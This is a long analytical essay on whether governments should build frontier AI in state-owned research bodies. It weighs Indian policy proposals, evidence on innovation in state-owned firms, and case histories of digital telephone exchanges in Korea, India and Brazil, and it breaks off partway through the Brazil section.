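# State-owned enterprises and frontier AI: what government research bodies in telecommunications, space and nuclear energy delivered

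## Government research bodies and the proposal to build frontier AI in one

A government research body is an organisation that a state owns or mainly funds to develop technology. Such bodies developed telephone exchanges in South Korea and India, launch rockets in the United States and India, and nuclear reactors in France, Britain and Canada. Some of the results matched the best foreign products, while others found no buyer outside the home market. People now cite this mixed record when debating whether governments should build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in organisations they own.

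### The dispute

In January 2026 the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group published *India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026). In the foreword, Pankaj Saran, a former diplomat who heads the New Delhi think tank NatStrat, argues that India's success in space, atomic energy and vaccines shows it can produce leading science and technology with limited resources, and that it can therefore do the same in AI.

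Waslekar and colleagues credit the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) and the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, with a clear national mission, heavy investment in training and keeping staff, decades of sustained funding, freedom from short-term political interference, and a habit of designing around shortages. They also credit them with close work with universities and industry, and a culture of safety. They therefore propose a national mission on AI for scientific discovery, modelled on ISRO, with ten to twelve research centres and a large share of private money. They want an ecosystem that does not depend too much on the government, and do not ask for a state-owned AI company. They complain that Indian firms treat the state as a customer instead of investing themselves.

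The inference has two weak points. Vaccines fit it poorly, because the Serum Institute of India, the country's largest vaccine maker, is a private company. A list of features taken only from successful organisations also cannot show which features produced the success, because bodies that failed may have had a clear mission, well-trained engineers and patient funding too.

Inder Gopal of the Indian Institute of Science and D. Manjunath of IIT Bombay consider the same history in *Desi AI* (Gopal and Manjunath, 2026), a *Financial Express* article of 17 February. They do not mention *India's AI Gambit*, but they answer its reasoning. They take government involvement for granted, ask what form it should take, and conclude that the outcome depends on who makes the decisions. Planners and officials, they argue, tend to fund what already looks successful, and they cite Japan's Fifth Generation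 computer project of the 1980s as an example of the result. They think people who work in a field have a better chance of seeing where it will go next.

Gopal and Manjunath take their successful cases from the United States and Taiwan. DARPA, the American defence research agency, left the design of the internet to technologists such as David Clark of MIT, who preferred working code to elaborate specifications. Taiwan put a semiconductor executive in charge of its investment in chip manufacturing, which produced TSMC, now the leading contract manufacturer of chips. They conclude that experts must be in charge, "not merely advisers without power or risk of failure". Their account contains two historical errors. The US Air Force, not DARPA, paid for Paul Baran's early work on packet switching at the RAND Corporation, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, made his career at Texas Instruments, not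 at Intel. Neither error affects the main claim, though three or four well-known cases can only illustrate it.

Vasu Eda makes the organisational side of the claim more precise in ThePrint's *India's AI Mission is flying blind without technocrats*. DARPA has about 220 people. Its programme managers come from industry, universities or government laboratories, and they define the problem, set the milestones and decide where the money goes. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that began in 2024 with 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion), has technical staff, but they lack that authority. It spent 32 per cent of its allocation in the financial year 2025–26, and its next budget fell by half. The underspending shows that a shortage of money was not the immediate obstacle, though it does not prove that the wrong people were making the decisions.

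A third Indian position, between these two, is that the state should pay for a capable Indian model and private firms should build on it. The economist Chidambaran Iyer argues for this in Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment*. Iyer's precedents are the Centre for Development of Telematics (C-DOT), which designed a cheap and rugged telephone switch in the 1980s and passed it to several competing manufacturers, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a shared system for instant payments on which banks and other firms run their own apps. Eda has already objected to the second precedent, on the grounds that UPI's technical requirements were known and the task was to carry them out at scale, whereas frontier AI requires original research and the judgement to abandon what does not work.

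A state might want its own model because a country that rents its AI can lose access to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points to American export rules on AI chips, which Washington has withdrawn but might bring back, and to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity abilities. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) raises the same concern about dependence on American companies, and adds that Canadian companies are not a full remedy because they also operate for profit.

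In Singapore in May 2026, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry, citing safety and the power that a handful of firms would otherwise hold. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, grants that the argument has some force for the most capable models, but replies that bureaucracies favour caution and accountability over the trial and error that produces breakthroughs. State ownership might make AI safer but would very likely also make it slower and weaker. Adam Thierer opposes public ownership more strongly in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and treats the calls for it as a reaction that every major technological revolution provokes.

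These proposals differ in what the state would own. It could pay for shared computers, commission a model from a private firm or run a laboratory. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) observes that countries take different paths and accept different trade-offs. The record of government research bodies in telecommunications, space and nuclear energy is most directly relevant to running a laboratory.

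### What building a frontier model takes

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In the first and most expensive stage of training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of writing and code. The second stage trains the model on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check. This enables it to answer questions, write software or carry out a long piece of work.

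Computing power is the largest expense. Developers train frontier models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and each developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of them, along with data centres and electricity. Waslekar and colleagues put India's stock in late 2025 at 38,000 GPUs, against 850,000 high-end chips in the United States and 110,000 in China. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that American firms supplied all of India's GPUs. A public laboratory in India would therefore still depend on foreign suppliers for its most important equipment.

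Building frontier AI also requires data and researchers. Text from the internet is widely available, but developers also pay for specialised material and for people who can write and grade difficult tasks. Few researchers have trained a model at the largest scale, and those who have can choose among wealthy employers.

Outsiders most easily overlook how much repetition the research requires. Nobody can calculate in advance which design, mixture of data or training method will work best, so researchers try their ideas on small models, drop most of them and test the rest at larger scale. Much of the computing power goes into these trials rather than the released model. Iyer points out in Policy Circle that a public model would need repeated training runs and could not be a one-time software project. A laboratory that must seek approval for each attempt, or defend each failure, will make fewer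 attempts.

Estimates of the cost depend on what they include. Waslekar and colleagues cite Fathom-R1-14B, a mathematical model that the Mumbai company Fractal produced for about $499, as proof that India doesn't need large resources. That sum covered only the last stage of training. Fractal started from a model that Chinese companies had already paid to train, and Fathom is strong in competition mathematics, not in general ability.

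*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from the papers Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares, that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion in hand, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. The IndiaAI Mission's entire budget is less than one per cent of the money raised. Anthropic had used up little of its investors' capital, and in the first half of 2026 it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Customers now pay for much of its research, so it matters whether a public laboratory could keep what it earns.

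In late 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and these are some months behind the American models. All of these developers are private firms. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Carnival*, attributes the Chinese success to state direction and long-term capital, and notes that India has no equivalent of DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi. If that is right, it is evidence for state support of private developers, since none of those three models was made by a government research body.

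### The organisations and their legal forms

Six government research bodies recur in the history of telecommunications, space and nuclear energy:

- C-DOT, which the Indian government founded in August 1984 to design telephone exchanges;
- the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), South Korea's public laboratory for telephone and computer technology;
- ISRO, which builds India's satellites and the rockets that launch them;
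- NASA, the civil space agency of the United States since 1958;
- India's Department of Atomic Energy, which has run the country's nuclear research since 1954;
- the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, which developed both reactors and nuclear weapons after 1945.

These bodies do not all have the same legal form, and the form settles several questions central to the dispute. The table compares five forms by who holds four basic powers. Two of its examples, EDF (the French state's electricity company) and Los Alamos (the American nuclear weapons laboratory), are not on the list above.

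| Form and example | Who appoints the head | Who sets pay | Who approves spending | Who keeps the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government department: India's Department of Atomic Energy | The central government | The central government, on public service scales | Parliament votes the budget; the Atomic Energy Commission decides within it | The treasury |
| Autonomous society: C-DOT | The government | The society, under rules that the government accepts | Parliament votes a grant to the ministry; the society's council divides it | The society, though the ministry can reduce its next grant |
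| Government-funded institute: ETRI | A public research council that oversees such institutes | The institute, within government limits | The legislature votes the basic grant; ministries and firms pay for projects they commission | The institute, which shares royalties with its inventors |
| State-owned company: EDF | The French president, on the board's proposal | The company, under industry-wide rules; the state caps the chief executive's salary | The board, with the state as shareholder | The company; the state may take a dividend |
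| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory: Los Alamos | The contractor, with the government's consent | The contractor, within terms that the government approves | Congress votes the money; the Department of Energy sets the work | The contractor earns a fee; most licence income returns to research |

Ministers have the most direct control over a government department, but its managers have the least freedom to offer higher pay than private employers or to reinvest its revenue. ISRO, which belongs to India's Department of Space, and NASA both work largely under these conditions. A state-owned company can fund itself from sales, but a laboratory in its early years has nothing to sell. The CEA falls between a department and a company. It is a public establishment with its own legal identity and budget, and the government appoints its head.

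At Los Alamos, a contractor-operated laboratory, the American government owns the site and decides what the work is for, but a private consortium employs the scientists, who are not civil servants. This arrangement is relevant to AI because of pay. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes to bring the salaries of the best-paid AI researchers into line with the civil service and to let those who object "go elsewhere". Few people know how to train the largest models, and many of them might leave.

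However, a research body's legal form does not fully determine whether its experts make the decisions. C-DOT's *Corporate Profile* describes it as an autonomous centre, registered as a society under an 1860 act. The minister of communications chairs its senior board. Ministers and officials hold seven of the twelve seats, the head of the state telephone company BSNL holds another, and C-DOT's own managers hold the remaining four. A second board, chaired by the ministry's top civil servant, includes the head of the state-owned equipment maker ITI. C-DOT's owner, its main customer and a manufacturer therefore all oversee its engineers. This can help a laboratory by showing it early what the network needs and giving it ready access to a buyer, but it can also leave technical choices to people with other responsibilities. Applying Gopal and Manjunath's test of whether experts decide or merely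 advise therefore requires examining what happened when a design ran late or a better one appeared abroad, as well as the statute.

Two questions follow for telecommunications, space and nuclear energy. Did their government research bodies deliver globally competitive technology, meaning technology close to the best available in performance and price, and chosen by buyers who were free to choose another? If only some did, was the difference due to the decision-makers, the funding, the customer or the nature of the technology?

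## How to judge whether a state body succeeded, and what general studies of state ownership find

Whether a government research body succeeded depends on what one counts. A rocket may reach orbit and still cost twice as much as a foreign one, and a laboratory whose product nobody wants may train engineers who later build a good one elsewhere. Four measures keep these outcomes apart:

- lag: the number of years between the leading firm's first delivery of a working product and the public body's;
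- performance and full cost: how the product compares with the best rival on sale at the time, counting development, subsidies and repairs as well as manufacture;
- free sales: how much of it went to buyers who could have chosen another supplier without penalty;
- spillovers: the benefits that reach other organisations, such as trained engineers and new firms.

A five-year lag matters little for a reactor that will run for half a century, but it can make a computing product obsolete by the time it is released. Officials can easily understate the full cost of a product by quoting the cost of making one more unit and leaving out the years of research. Exports are usually the best evidence that buyers chose a product freely, unless the seller's government lent them the money on condition that they bought it.

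An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose a national laboratory develops a weather radar and delivers the first one in 2016, six years after the leading foreign maker. The two radars detect storms at the same distance. The laboratory spent $200 million on development and sells 100 radars, which adds $2 million per radar to the manufacturing cost of $7 million. The full cost of each radar is therefore $9 million, compared with $10 million for the foreign one.

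The national weather service, which by law must buy from the laboratory, buys 96 of the 100 radars. Three go to foreign governments under aid loans that exclude other suppliers. In the same years, foreign weather services that hold open competitions buy 400 radars, one of them from the laboratory.

The radar meets the cost test but fails the test of sales to buyers who are free to choose. Those buyers probably saw a drawback not reflected in the cost comparison, such as slow repairs or awkward software. The guaranteed orders also helped keep the cost low. With only 25 sales, each radar would cost $15 million, including $8 million for development. If forty of the engineers later start a successful company making ship radars, the country has gained something, but the weather radar is still not globally competitive.

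### Why the best-known cases mislead

Historians write more about successful laboratories than about cancelled projects, so a fair test would count every project that governments began in a field and how many worked. Arguments for public research rarely do this. In *Innovation in State-owned Enterprises*, Belloc (2014) argues that state ownership does not in itself hold back innovation. The evidence includes Google's first algorithm, supported by a US National Science Foundation grant, and monoclonal antibodies, discovered by scientists at Britain's Medical Research Council. These examples do not show how many other public projects failed.

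Sales in a protected home market are another poor guide, because customers who have no alternative keep ordering whether the product is good or bad. Protection does not prove failure either, since it can give a young product time to improve. Sales become informative once customers are free to buy elsewhere.

The hardest problem is that nobody can observe what the same money and people would have produced in private hands. The economist Roger Noll argues in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era* (2003) that this distorts American programmes, because Congress often asks agencies for examples of commercial success, which encourages them to back the projects that industry most wants to pursue anyway. In one federal scheme for small businesses, companies that won grants appear to have cut their own research spending by about the same amount. The grants therefore seem to have added almost no research,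 but the agency could still count the companies' products as successes.

Noll also points out that if all the capable scientists already have research jobs, a new public programme must hire them away from other work. Their pay rises, and the country gets different research instead of more. A list of what the programme produced leaves out the work those scientists would otherwise have done.

### Owning, paying and running

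A state can own an organisation, pay for its research, or run it from day to day without doing the other two. Popular accounts often confuse these roles. DARPA paid for the early internet, but universities and private firms built most of it. Google's algorithm came from a university with a public grant, so we can learn something from it about funding but little about state-owned companies.

In the 1990s the American government gave about $100 million a year to SEMATECH, a consortium of chip manufacturers. According to *Privatizing Public Research* (Cohen and Noll, 1995), a board made up mainly of the member companies chose the projects, and the government had one representative on it. Contractor-operated laboratories such as Los Alamos are publicly owned and funded but privately managed.

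During the race to the Moon, private contractors employed about 90 per cent of the people working for NASA in 1965, according to Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft of *Moonshot*. The landing is therefore good evidence that public money and a public goal can produce a difficult technology, but much weaker evidence that a government should employ the engineers itself.

### Studies of state-owned companies

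Most statistical work on state ownership is about commercial companies, not laboratories. Belloc's review, which contains no new data, accepts that most studies find state-owned companies less efficient than private ones. But it objects that many of these studies examined electricity, water and other industries with little competition, and that they measured short-term results such as profit, which are weak evidence about innovation.

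Belloc summarises studies that followed companies through privatisation. In these studies, newly privatised companies spent less on research but got more and better patents from it, apparently because they turned to work with a clearer commercial use. Belloc gives the direction of these changes but not their size. The results could mean that the companies cut waste, or that they dropped long-term research whose benefits would have gone largely to others.

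Studies of China have much larger samples. *From Made in China to Innovated in China*, by Wei, Xie and Zhang, compares industrial firms between 2005 and 2007. Private firms obtained 6.5 patents for every 10 million yuan of research spending, foreign-invested firms 7.6 and state firms 2.2. Yet in all but the largest size group, state firms received about three to four times as much subsidy, relative to their sales, as private firms did.

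Private firms produced more patents for their research spending than state firms did, and their lead was proportionally larger among big firms. Dividing patents by research spending within each size group gives 14 patents per 10 million yuan for the smallest private firms and 11 for the smallest state firms. Among the largest fifth, which did nearly all the research in the state sector, private firms produced 4.5 and state firms 1.8. Wei and colleagues also ran a regression that followed the same firms over time, and found that extra research spending raised patenting by less in state firms. However, they counted every type of Chinese patent, including minor improvements and designs.

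Privatised Chinese companies produced 26 per cent more patents than state-owned ones but fewer than companies the state had never owned, according to an estimate by Ann Harrison and colleagues reported in ITIF's *Former Chinese State-Owned Enterprises Produce More Patents* (2019).

Wu and Sun (2024), in *Privatization of SOEs and its innovation performance*, reached the opposite conclusion about privatisation. They matched 17,668 state firms privatised between 1999 and 2009 with similar firms that remained state-owned, and compared the two groups before and after the sale. They counted only invention patents, which Chinese examiners check for technical substance. Privatised firms filed about 0.10 fewer applications a year than the comparison group. The average fall is small because fewer than 5 per cent of state firms had ever filed one, and among those that had, it was about 0.53 a year.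 The average quality of each patent, judged by citations and by whether the patent office granted it, did not change detectably.

Wu and Sun suggest that some earlier studies mistook a general rise in Chinese patenting for an effect of privatisation. Their own result is fragile. When they used a Poisson regression, which suits counts that are mostly zero, the estimates were still negative but too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. A Tsinghua University institute devoted to state-owned enterprises funded the research.

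The Chinese findings are more compatible than they seem. A state firm can produce fewer patents per yuan than a private firm, and its total can still fall after privatisation if the new owners cut the research budget. This would also fit the earlier privatisation studies, in which spending fell and productivity rose. A government that cares about total output could therefore draw a different lesson from the same firms than one that cares about value for money.

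Regional conditions also seem to matter. *Innovation of Chinese POEs and SOEs*, which uses a World Bank survey, reports that private firms were more innovative than state firms only in provinces with well-developed markets. Wu and Sun suggest this is because state ownership can give a company the credit and security that long research projects need where banks and courts work badly. In their data, privatisation seemed to do more harm in such regions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

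State companies compare more favourably with private ones in Europe. Castelnovo (2022), in *Innovation in private and state-owned enterprises*, examined patents in the European Union from 2011 to 2018. State companies did better on average in chemicals, motor vehicles, gas and electricity, but there was no significant difference in high-tech manufacturing. Bortolotti, Fotak and Wolfe (2019), in *Innovation at State-Owned Enterprises*, found that listed state companies invested more in research than private ones, because banks lent to them more readily. The advantage disappeared where politicians who faced elections controlled the company, or where its managers were political appointees.

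That last result supports part of Belloc's case. Belloc attributes the poor record of state companies to weak supervision, lack of competition, corruption and political interference, all of which a well-governed country can reduce. But a government that owns a company usually appoints its managers too, and must then refrain from using that power for political ends. Some governments manage this. A country deciding whether to create a state company has to judge whether its own government would.

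Patents are also an imperfect substitute for the four measures, because they record new ideas but not how late a product arrived or whether anyone chose to buy it. Clo, Florio and Rentocchini (2020), who studied telecommunications companies, called the existing evidence on ownership and innovation far from conclusive. That evidence does not justify a confident forecast about a new public laboratory.

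### American commercial projects and the space race

Unlike patent counts, case studies can follow a project from the original decision to its end. In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) examined six federally funded American programmes to develop commercial technology: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor (which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses), solar cells and synthetic fuels.

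In Anne Michaud's interview *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen summarized the verdicts. Only communications satellites had clearly repaid the investment. Solar cells were a technical success but had no large industry at the time. Cohen called the other four failures because the government learned that the ideas would not work and did not change course. Losing money was not her reason, since research can reasonably show that an idea will not work.

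The breeder reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, is the clearest example. In the 1960s planners predicted that electricity demand would grow fast, uranium would run short and the market for ordinary reactors would boom. By 1975 all three predictions had proved wrong. The government kept trying to build the plant for another eight years, and as its estimated cost grew, officials cut the smaller-scale research that might have been useful later. Cohen's explanation was that the project gave work to subcontractors all over the country, so members of Congress had reason to protect it.

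Politics could also end a project that was going well. According to Noll, the satellite and solar programmes each supported several competing approaches and had good early results, but the government cancelled them prematurely once some companies began to lose out. Noll thinks officials avoid such competitions because they do not want to be responsible for a firm's failure.

Six programmes from one country cannot establish how often governments fail. Private contractors also did much of the work, so the book is mainly a test of public funding and political control. Verdicts can also change with time. Solar power, for example, has since become one of the world's largest energy industries, although Chinese manufacturers now dominate panel production.

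Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley estimated statistically what would have happened without NASA's spending. NASA chose firms that were already strong and might have grown anyway, so simply comparing places that received contracts with places that did not would be misleading. Kantor and Whalley instead searched American patents from before 1958 for technical terms similar to those in declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. They used the matches to identify which industries in which counties already had relevant skills before NASA existed. They then compared the growth of those industries with that of others, before and after the space race began. Their 2023 draft covers 86 urban counties and 19 manufacturing industries from 1947 to 1992.

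In *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025), an interview about the published results, Kantor says employment, output and capital in the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to other industries. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with the 60 to 80 cents that Florida State University (2026) gives as usual for government spending. The firms grew without becoming noticeably more productive, and the effects were not much larger twenty years after the Moon landing. The published article, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), describes the economic effects as modest.

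This is the best evidence available on spillovers from the space race, and it counts against the common claim that Apollo paid for itself through them. But the estimates leave out NASA's own research centres, universities, the spread of technology abroad and all effects outside manufacturing. Much of the value of communications satellites, the one clear success in Cohen's list, came from telephone and television services, which manufacturing data would miss. Whalley advises judging such a programme by how much the mission was worth.

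### What the theories predict

The Hungarian economist János Kornai gave the best-known reason to expect state bodies to fail. In 1979 he described the soft budget constraint in socialist economies, where a firm expects the state to cover its losses through subsidies, tax relief or cheap loans. Its managers then have little reason to abandon a project that is going badly. The economists Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu later extended this argument to research. They argued that an organisation that cannot easily stop projects once they begin has to screen proposals heavily beforehand, which causes delay and leads it to reject ideas whose value only a trial could reveal.

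Belloc answers that soft budgets are not unique to state ownership. European Union rules generally forbid governments to subsidise companies, including those they own, and governments rescued private firms too during the financial crisis. As of 2014, Belloc knew of no study that had measured how a soft budget affects innovation in a company. Financial pressure may discourage research that takes years to produce returns. Both sides have a point. Covering losses lets researchers continue after a failed experiment, which they need, but it also lets a programme continue after its purpose has gone, as happened at Clinch River.

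Kornai's theory is about what happens when projects go wrong, so a successful state laboratory would not refute it. Evidence against it would be a group of public bodies that were all confident of rescue but still closed their weak projects as quickly as private firms at risk of bankruptcy.

Mazzoleni and Nelson (2010) ask which public research helped countries catch up with richer ones. They conclude that effective programmes were mostly in engineering and applied science, and worked on the problems of a well-defined group of users. On this view, a laboratory should do well when a particular customer needs its product and can report what is wrong with it. It would count against the theory if laboratories that worked closely with such users repeatedly produced nothing they adopted, or if laboratories without identifiable users produced technology that buyers freely chose.

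This view and Kornai's lead to different conclusions about guaranteed buyers. In the invented example, the national weather service is a user with a real problem, but because its purchase is guaranteed, the radar laboratory doesn't risk losing the sale. Whether the laboratory improves probably depends on whether the weather service can reject a bad radar.

The sociologist Peter Evans compared the computer industries of South Korea, Brazil and India, and argued in 1995 that officials need "embedded autonomy" to succeed. Autonomy comes from recruitment on merit, stable careers and the ability to refuse favours, and without it well-connected officials end up serving particular companies. Officials also need close and regular contact with the firms they are trying to help, because otherwise they do not know what industry needs.

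Failures by bodies with both qualities would count against Evans's argument, as would successes by bodies that hired through patronage or had little contact with industry. The reasoning becomes circular if a body's success or failure is used to decide whether it was autonomous or captured. A fair test therefore has to establish, before looking at sales, how the body hired, who could overrule its engineers and how often they met manufacturers. Digital telephone exchanges suit such a test unusually well because public programmes in South Korea, India, Brazil and China all set out to build the same kind of product in the 1980s and early 1990s.

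## From laboratory to factory: digital telephone exchanges in Korea, India, Brazil and China

A telephone exchange connects a caller's line to the line of the person they are calling. Older exchanges did this with moving switches, which wore out and filled large rooms. A digital exchange is a specialised computer. It measures the sound of each voice thousands of times a second and turns the measurements into numbers. It then sends the numbers from many calls along one wire, giving each call its own short slot in a repeating cycle. To connect two people, it copies the numbers from one person's slot into the other's, a method called time-division switching.

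Controlling calls is harder than carrying them. The exchange must detect that someone has lifted a receiver, read the number dialled, find a free route and record the charge, all for thousands of callers at once. It must also work with every older exchange in the network and keep running while engineers repair it. Most of the effort therefore goes into software and testing. A program that works well with 500 lines may fail with 10,000 because many more calls arrive at once.

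Developing a large exchange cost about $375 million on average, according to Hobday's 1985 study for the United Nations, *The Brazilian Telecommunication Industry*. The American company ITT spent between $300 million and $500 million on its System 1240, and Swiss developers appear to have given up after spending more than $100 million. The sellers of sixteen large systems were competing for export orders worth only $2 billion to $3 billion a year, so they offered generous terms. ITT offered China 25 years' credit at 1 per cent interest. A government that chose to develop its own exchange could therefore have bought a foreign one cheaply instead.

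Hobday saw one advantage for latecomers in the design of digital exchanges, which consist of repeated modules, so a laboratory could build a small exchange first and enlarge it as its engineers learned. The laboratories in Korea, India and Brazil all did this.

### Korea: a laboratory with four manufacturers

*Keeping Pace with Globalisation* (Mani, 2005) reports that in the 1970s a Korean household could wait years for a telephone, and that a connection cost as much as $3,000 on the black market. In February 1976, economic ministers decided that Korea should develop its own exchange, which became the TDX (Time Division Exchange).

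ETRI's own history, *First Domestic Switchboard TDX*, describes a series of prototypes. The first connected 96 telephones. The history dates it to both 1977 and 1979, but 1979 is more likely because the same page dates the start of development to 1978. A 200-line version followed in 1980, by which time about 30 engineers had learned to design exchanges. In July 1982, a 500-line version began trial operation at a post office in Yongin, south of Seoul.

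ETRI asked the government for 24 billion won (about $33 million) and 1,300 researchers over the five years from 1982, at a time when a large factory cost about 5 billion won. The staffing figure is probably in person-years, since the whole institute employed only 1,547 people in 1997. Few people believed that Korean engineers could build a digital exchange. The 9,600-line TDX-1 carried its first public calls in April 1984. After two rounds of certification tests, it entered commercial service on 14 March 1986, ten years after the ministers' decision.

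The TDX-1 ran on hundreds of Z-80 processors, cheap chips also used in home computers. Each processor controlled a small part of the exchange and coordinated with the others by passing messages. This design reduced the cost and let separate teams develop and test different parts at the same time.

Mani attributes much of the project's success to the way Korea divided the work. ETRI designed the overall system and made the parts work together. Four manufacturers, Samsung, LG, Daewoo and Hanhwa, designed the components in detail, so their engineers already understood the exchange when production began. Korea Telecom, the state telephone company, specified what it needed, tested the results, paid for the research and bought the product. The manufacturers shared production almost equally. Each made about 47,000 lines in 1986, and by 1996 each had made between 2.2 million and 2.6 million.

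Korea relied partly on foreign technology. Mani reports that the original design drew on one from Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer, and ETRI staff said that imported components at first made up about half of the exchange. ETRI also overstates how early Korea was, calling it the fifth country to develop an electronic exchange. One of the institute's own engineers ranked Korea tenth in a 1999 history that Mani reproduces. That rank is plausible, but Korea cannot have been fifth, because companies from the United States, Canada, France, Sweden, Japan, Britain and West Germany all had digital exchanges in service before 1986.

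The exchange took several more years to displace foreign equipment. In 1989 Korean factories made 492,000 TDX lines, while the country imported 1.35 million lines of other exchanges. Domestic production overtook imports only in 1991. That year ETRI completed the TDX-10, which could serve 100,000 lines and handle 1.2 million call attempts in the busiest hour, twelve times as many as the TDX-1A of 1987.

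Over the same period, the average price of a digital exchange in Korea fell from a peak of $491 per line in 1989 to about $237 in 1993, according to figures from the economist Lynn Mytelka that Mani cites. Mytelka argues that a government with its own exchange can bargain harder with foreign suppliers. The timing fits, since imports fell to 237,000 lines in 1993 while domestic output reached 1.47 million. But computer chips were becoming cheaper everywhere, and foreign manufacturers were already cutting prices to win export orders. Measuring from the peak year also makes the fall look larger. Without figures from a similar country that had no exchange of its own, nobody can say how much of the saving came from the TDX.

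The price per line also omits the $213.9 million that Korea Telecom paid separately for research over the life of the project. Spread over the 9.4 million lines that the four companies had made by 1996, this adds only about $23 a line. Even with research included, Korea does not seem to have paid a high price for its independence.

Korea Telecom's purchases are weak evidence of quality, because it gave preference to Korean equipment. The United States objected to this for years, and in April 1996 the Korean ambassador promised in writing that American suppliers would receive equal treatment. Exports are better evidence. In the seven years from 1991, the four manufacturers sold more than 3.7 million lines, worth $709 million, to 23 countries. Cheap government loans were common in this trade, so some buyers may not have had a free choice, but a product that buyers disliked would be unlikely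 to sell so widely. The TDX reached the market years after its foreign rivals but still became a serious competitor, at least in countries that were building up their networks.

### India: a laboratory that bypassed the telephone department

C-DOT began in August 1984 and publicly promised to deliver in 36 months for 36 crore rupees (360 million rupees, or about $32 million). The budget was almost exactly what ETRI had requested, and less than a tenth of Hobday's average for a large foreign system. Accounts differ on the size of the exchange C-DOT promised. C-DOT's *Journey*, the centre's official timeline, mentions a family of exchanges but gives no size. In Voice&Data's *The C-DoT Story*, a former government official who worked with the founders recalls a 10,000-line exchange. By 1990 the press was judging the centre by a 40,000-line one.

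Sam Pitroda, a telecommunications engineer who had returned from the United States, guided C-DOT with the support of the prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi. In *Behind India's rise as IT power lies 25 years of C-DOT*, Pitroda (2009) calls C-DOT "essentially a bypass" around a telephone department full of bureaucracy and political interference. He thinks the department would have killed the project at once if it had been in charge. The average engineer was 23, and managers kept the paperwork away from them. Their leaders were more experienced. One had built a 10,000-line trial exchange in Delhi, and another had led a team that designed a digital exchange for the army but lost the contract to a rival with closer ties to the defence ministry.

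C-DOT developed its small exchanges quickly. It had an office exchange for 128 lines ready within five months of its founding, and 48 manufacturers signed agreements to make it in March 1986. In July 1986 the first rural exchange, also for 128 lines, opened at Kittur in the southern state of Karnataka. It needed no air conditioning, and a village technician could replace a circuit board without switching the exchange off. Foreign firms had paid little attention to the market for small rural exchanges. Eight manufacturers took licences for the rural exchange in early 1987. The telephone department planned to install one a day from April 1988 and was installing 25 a day by 1993.

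C-DOT was late in delivering its large exchange. It planned to build it by combining the modules of its small ones, and Pitroda's team believed the design could grow almost without limit. In early 1990, Tech Monitor reported that the Bangalore prototype, intended for 40,000 lines, could serve only 3,000. Pitroda said it would reach 40,000 by the end of that year. C-DOT did not finish even a 10,000-line exchange until December 1991, and its timeline dates the first 40,000-line exchange to December 1998. The Bangalore exchange passed 100,000 call attempts in its busiest hour in March 1993, when Korea already had a design for twelve times as many.

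By then C-DOT had lost its political protection. Gandhi's Congress party lost the election of November 1989, and the new communications minister, K. P. Unnikrishnan, ordered a report on the delays. A parliamentary committee reviewed the centre's work in early 1990, and by October an entirely new board had replaced the founders. The minister had reason to question the delays, since the prototype was far from its target. But because C-DOT had been freed from the telephone department, it depended on one politician, and the department had little reason to defend a product whose development it did not control.

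C-DOT's supporters also pointed to the price of its exchange. Tech Monitor put it at £360 a line, less than half the price of one from Alcatel, the French manufacturer whose equipment India was making under licence. At the exchange rate of the time, that was almost $600, more than the Korean average of $491 the year before. The two figures may not cover the same equipment, but a price well below Alcatel's in India was not necessarily low by world standards.

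The rural exchange still had a large effect. C-DOT reached its first million lines only in June 1992, so Voice&Data's figure of almost 60 per cent of Indian lines by the late 1980s cannot be right. According to Pitroda, more than 20 million C-DOT lines were in service by 2009. India had roughly 37 million fixed-line subscribers that year, so C-DOT's share may eventually have reached about half. C-DOT's first export order, from Vietnam in November 1991, was worth $65,000. Later exports, mainly of small exchanges, went to about 22 developing countries.

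### Brazil: a laboratory owned by its customer

Before 1974, four foreign companies (Ericsson, Siemens, ITT and the Japanese firm NEC) supplied more than 90 per cent of Brazil's telephone equipment. A new military government then used its power as the main buyer. Telebrás, the state company that controlled most of the country's telephone operators, threatened to cancel orders until the foreign firms sold majority control of their Brazilian subsidiaries to local investors. It also made Ericsson share the design of its exchange with its Brazilian engineers in return for an order of 800,000 lines.

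In 1976 Telebrás opened its own laboratory, CPqD, at Campinas, near São Paulo. According to Hobday, CPqD coordinated university research, built the prototypes and chose the firms that would manufacture them. Those firms usually joined before the design was finished, so that they could learn it by helping to develop it. A 1981 rule reserved half the market for CPqD's technology. The laboratory was therefore closely connected to both its customer and its manufacturers, as ETRI was in Korea.

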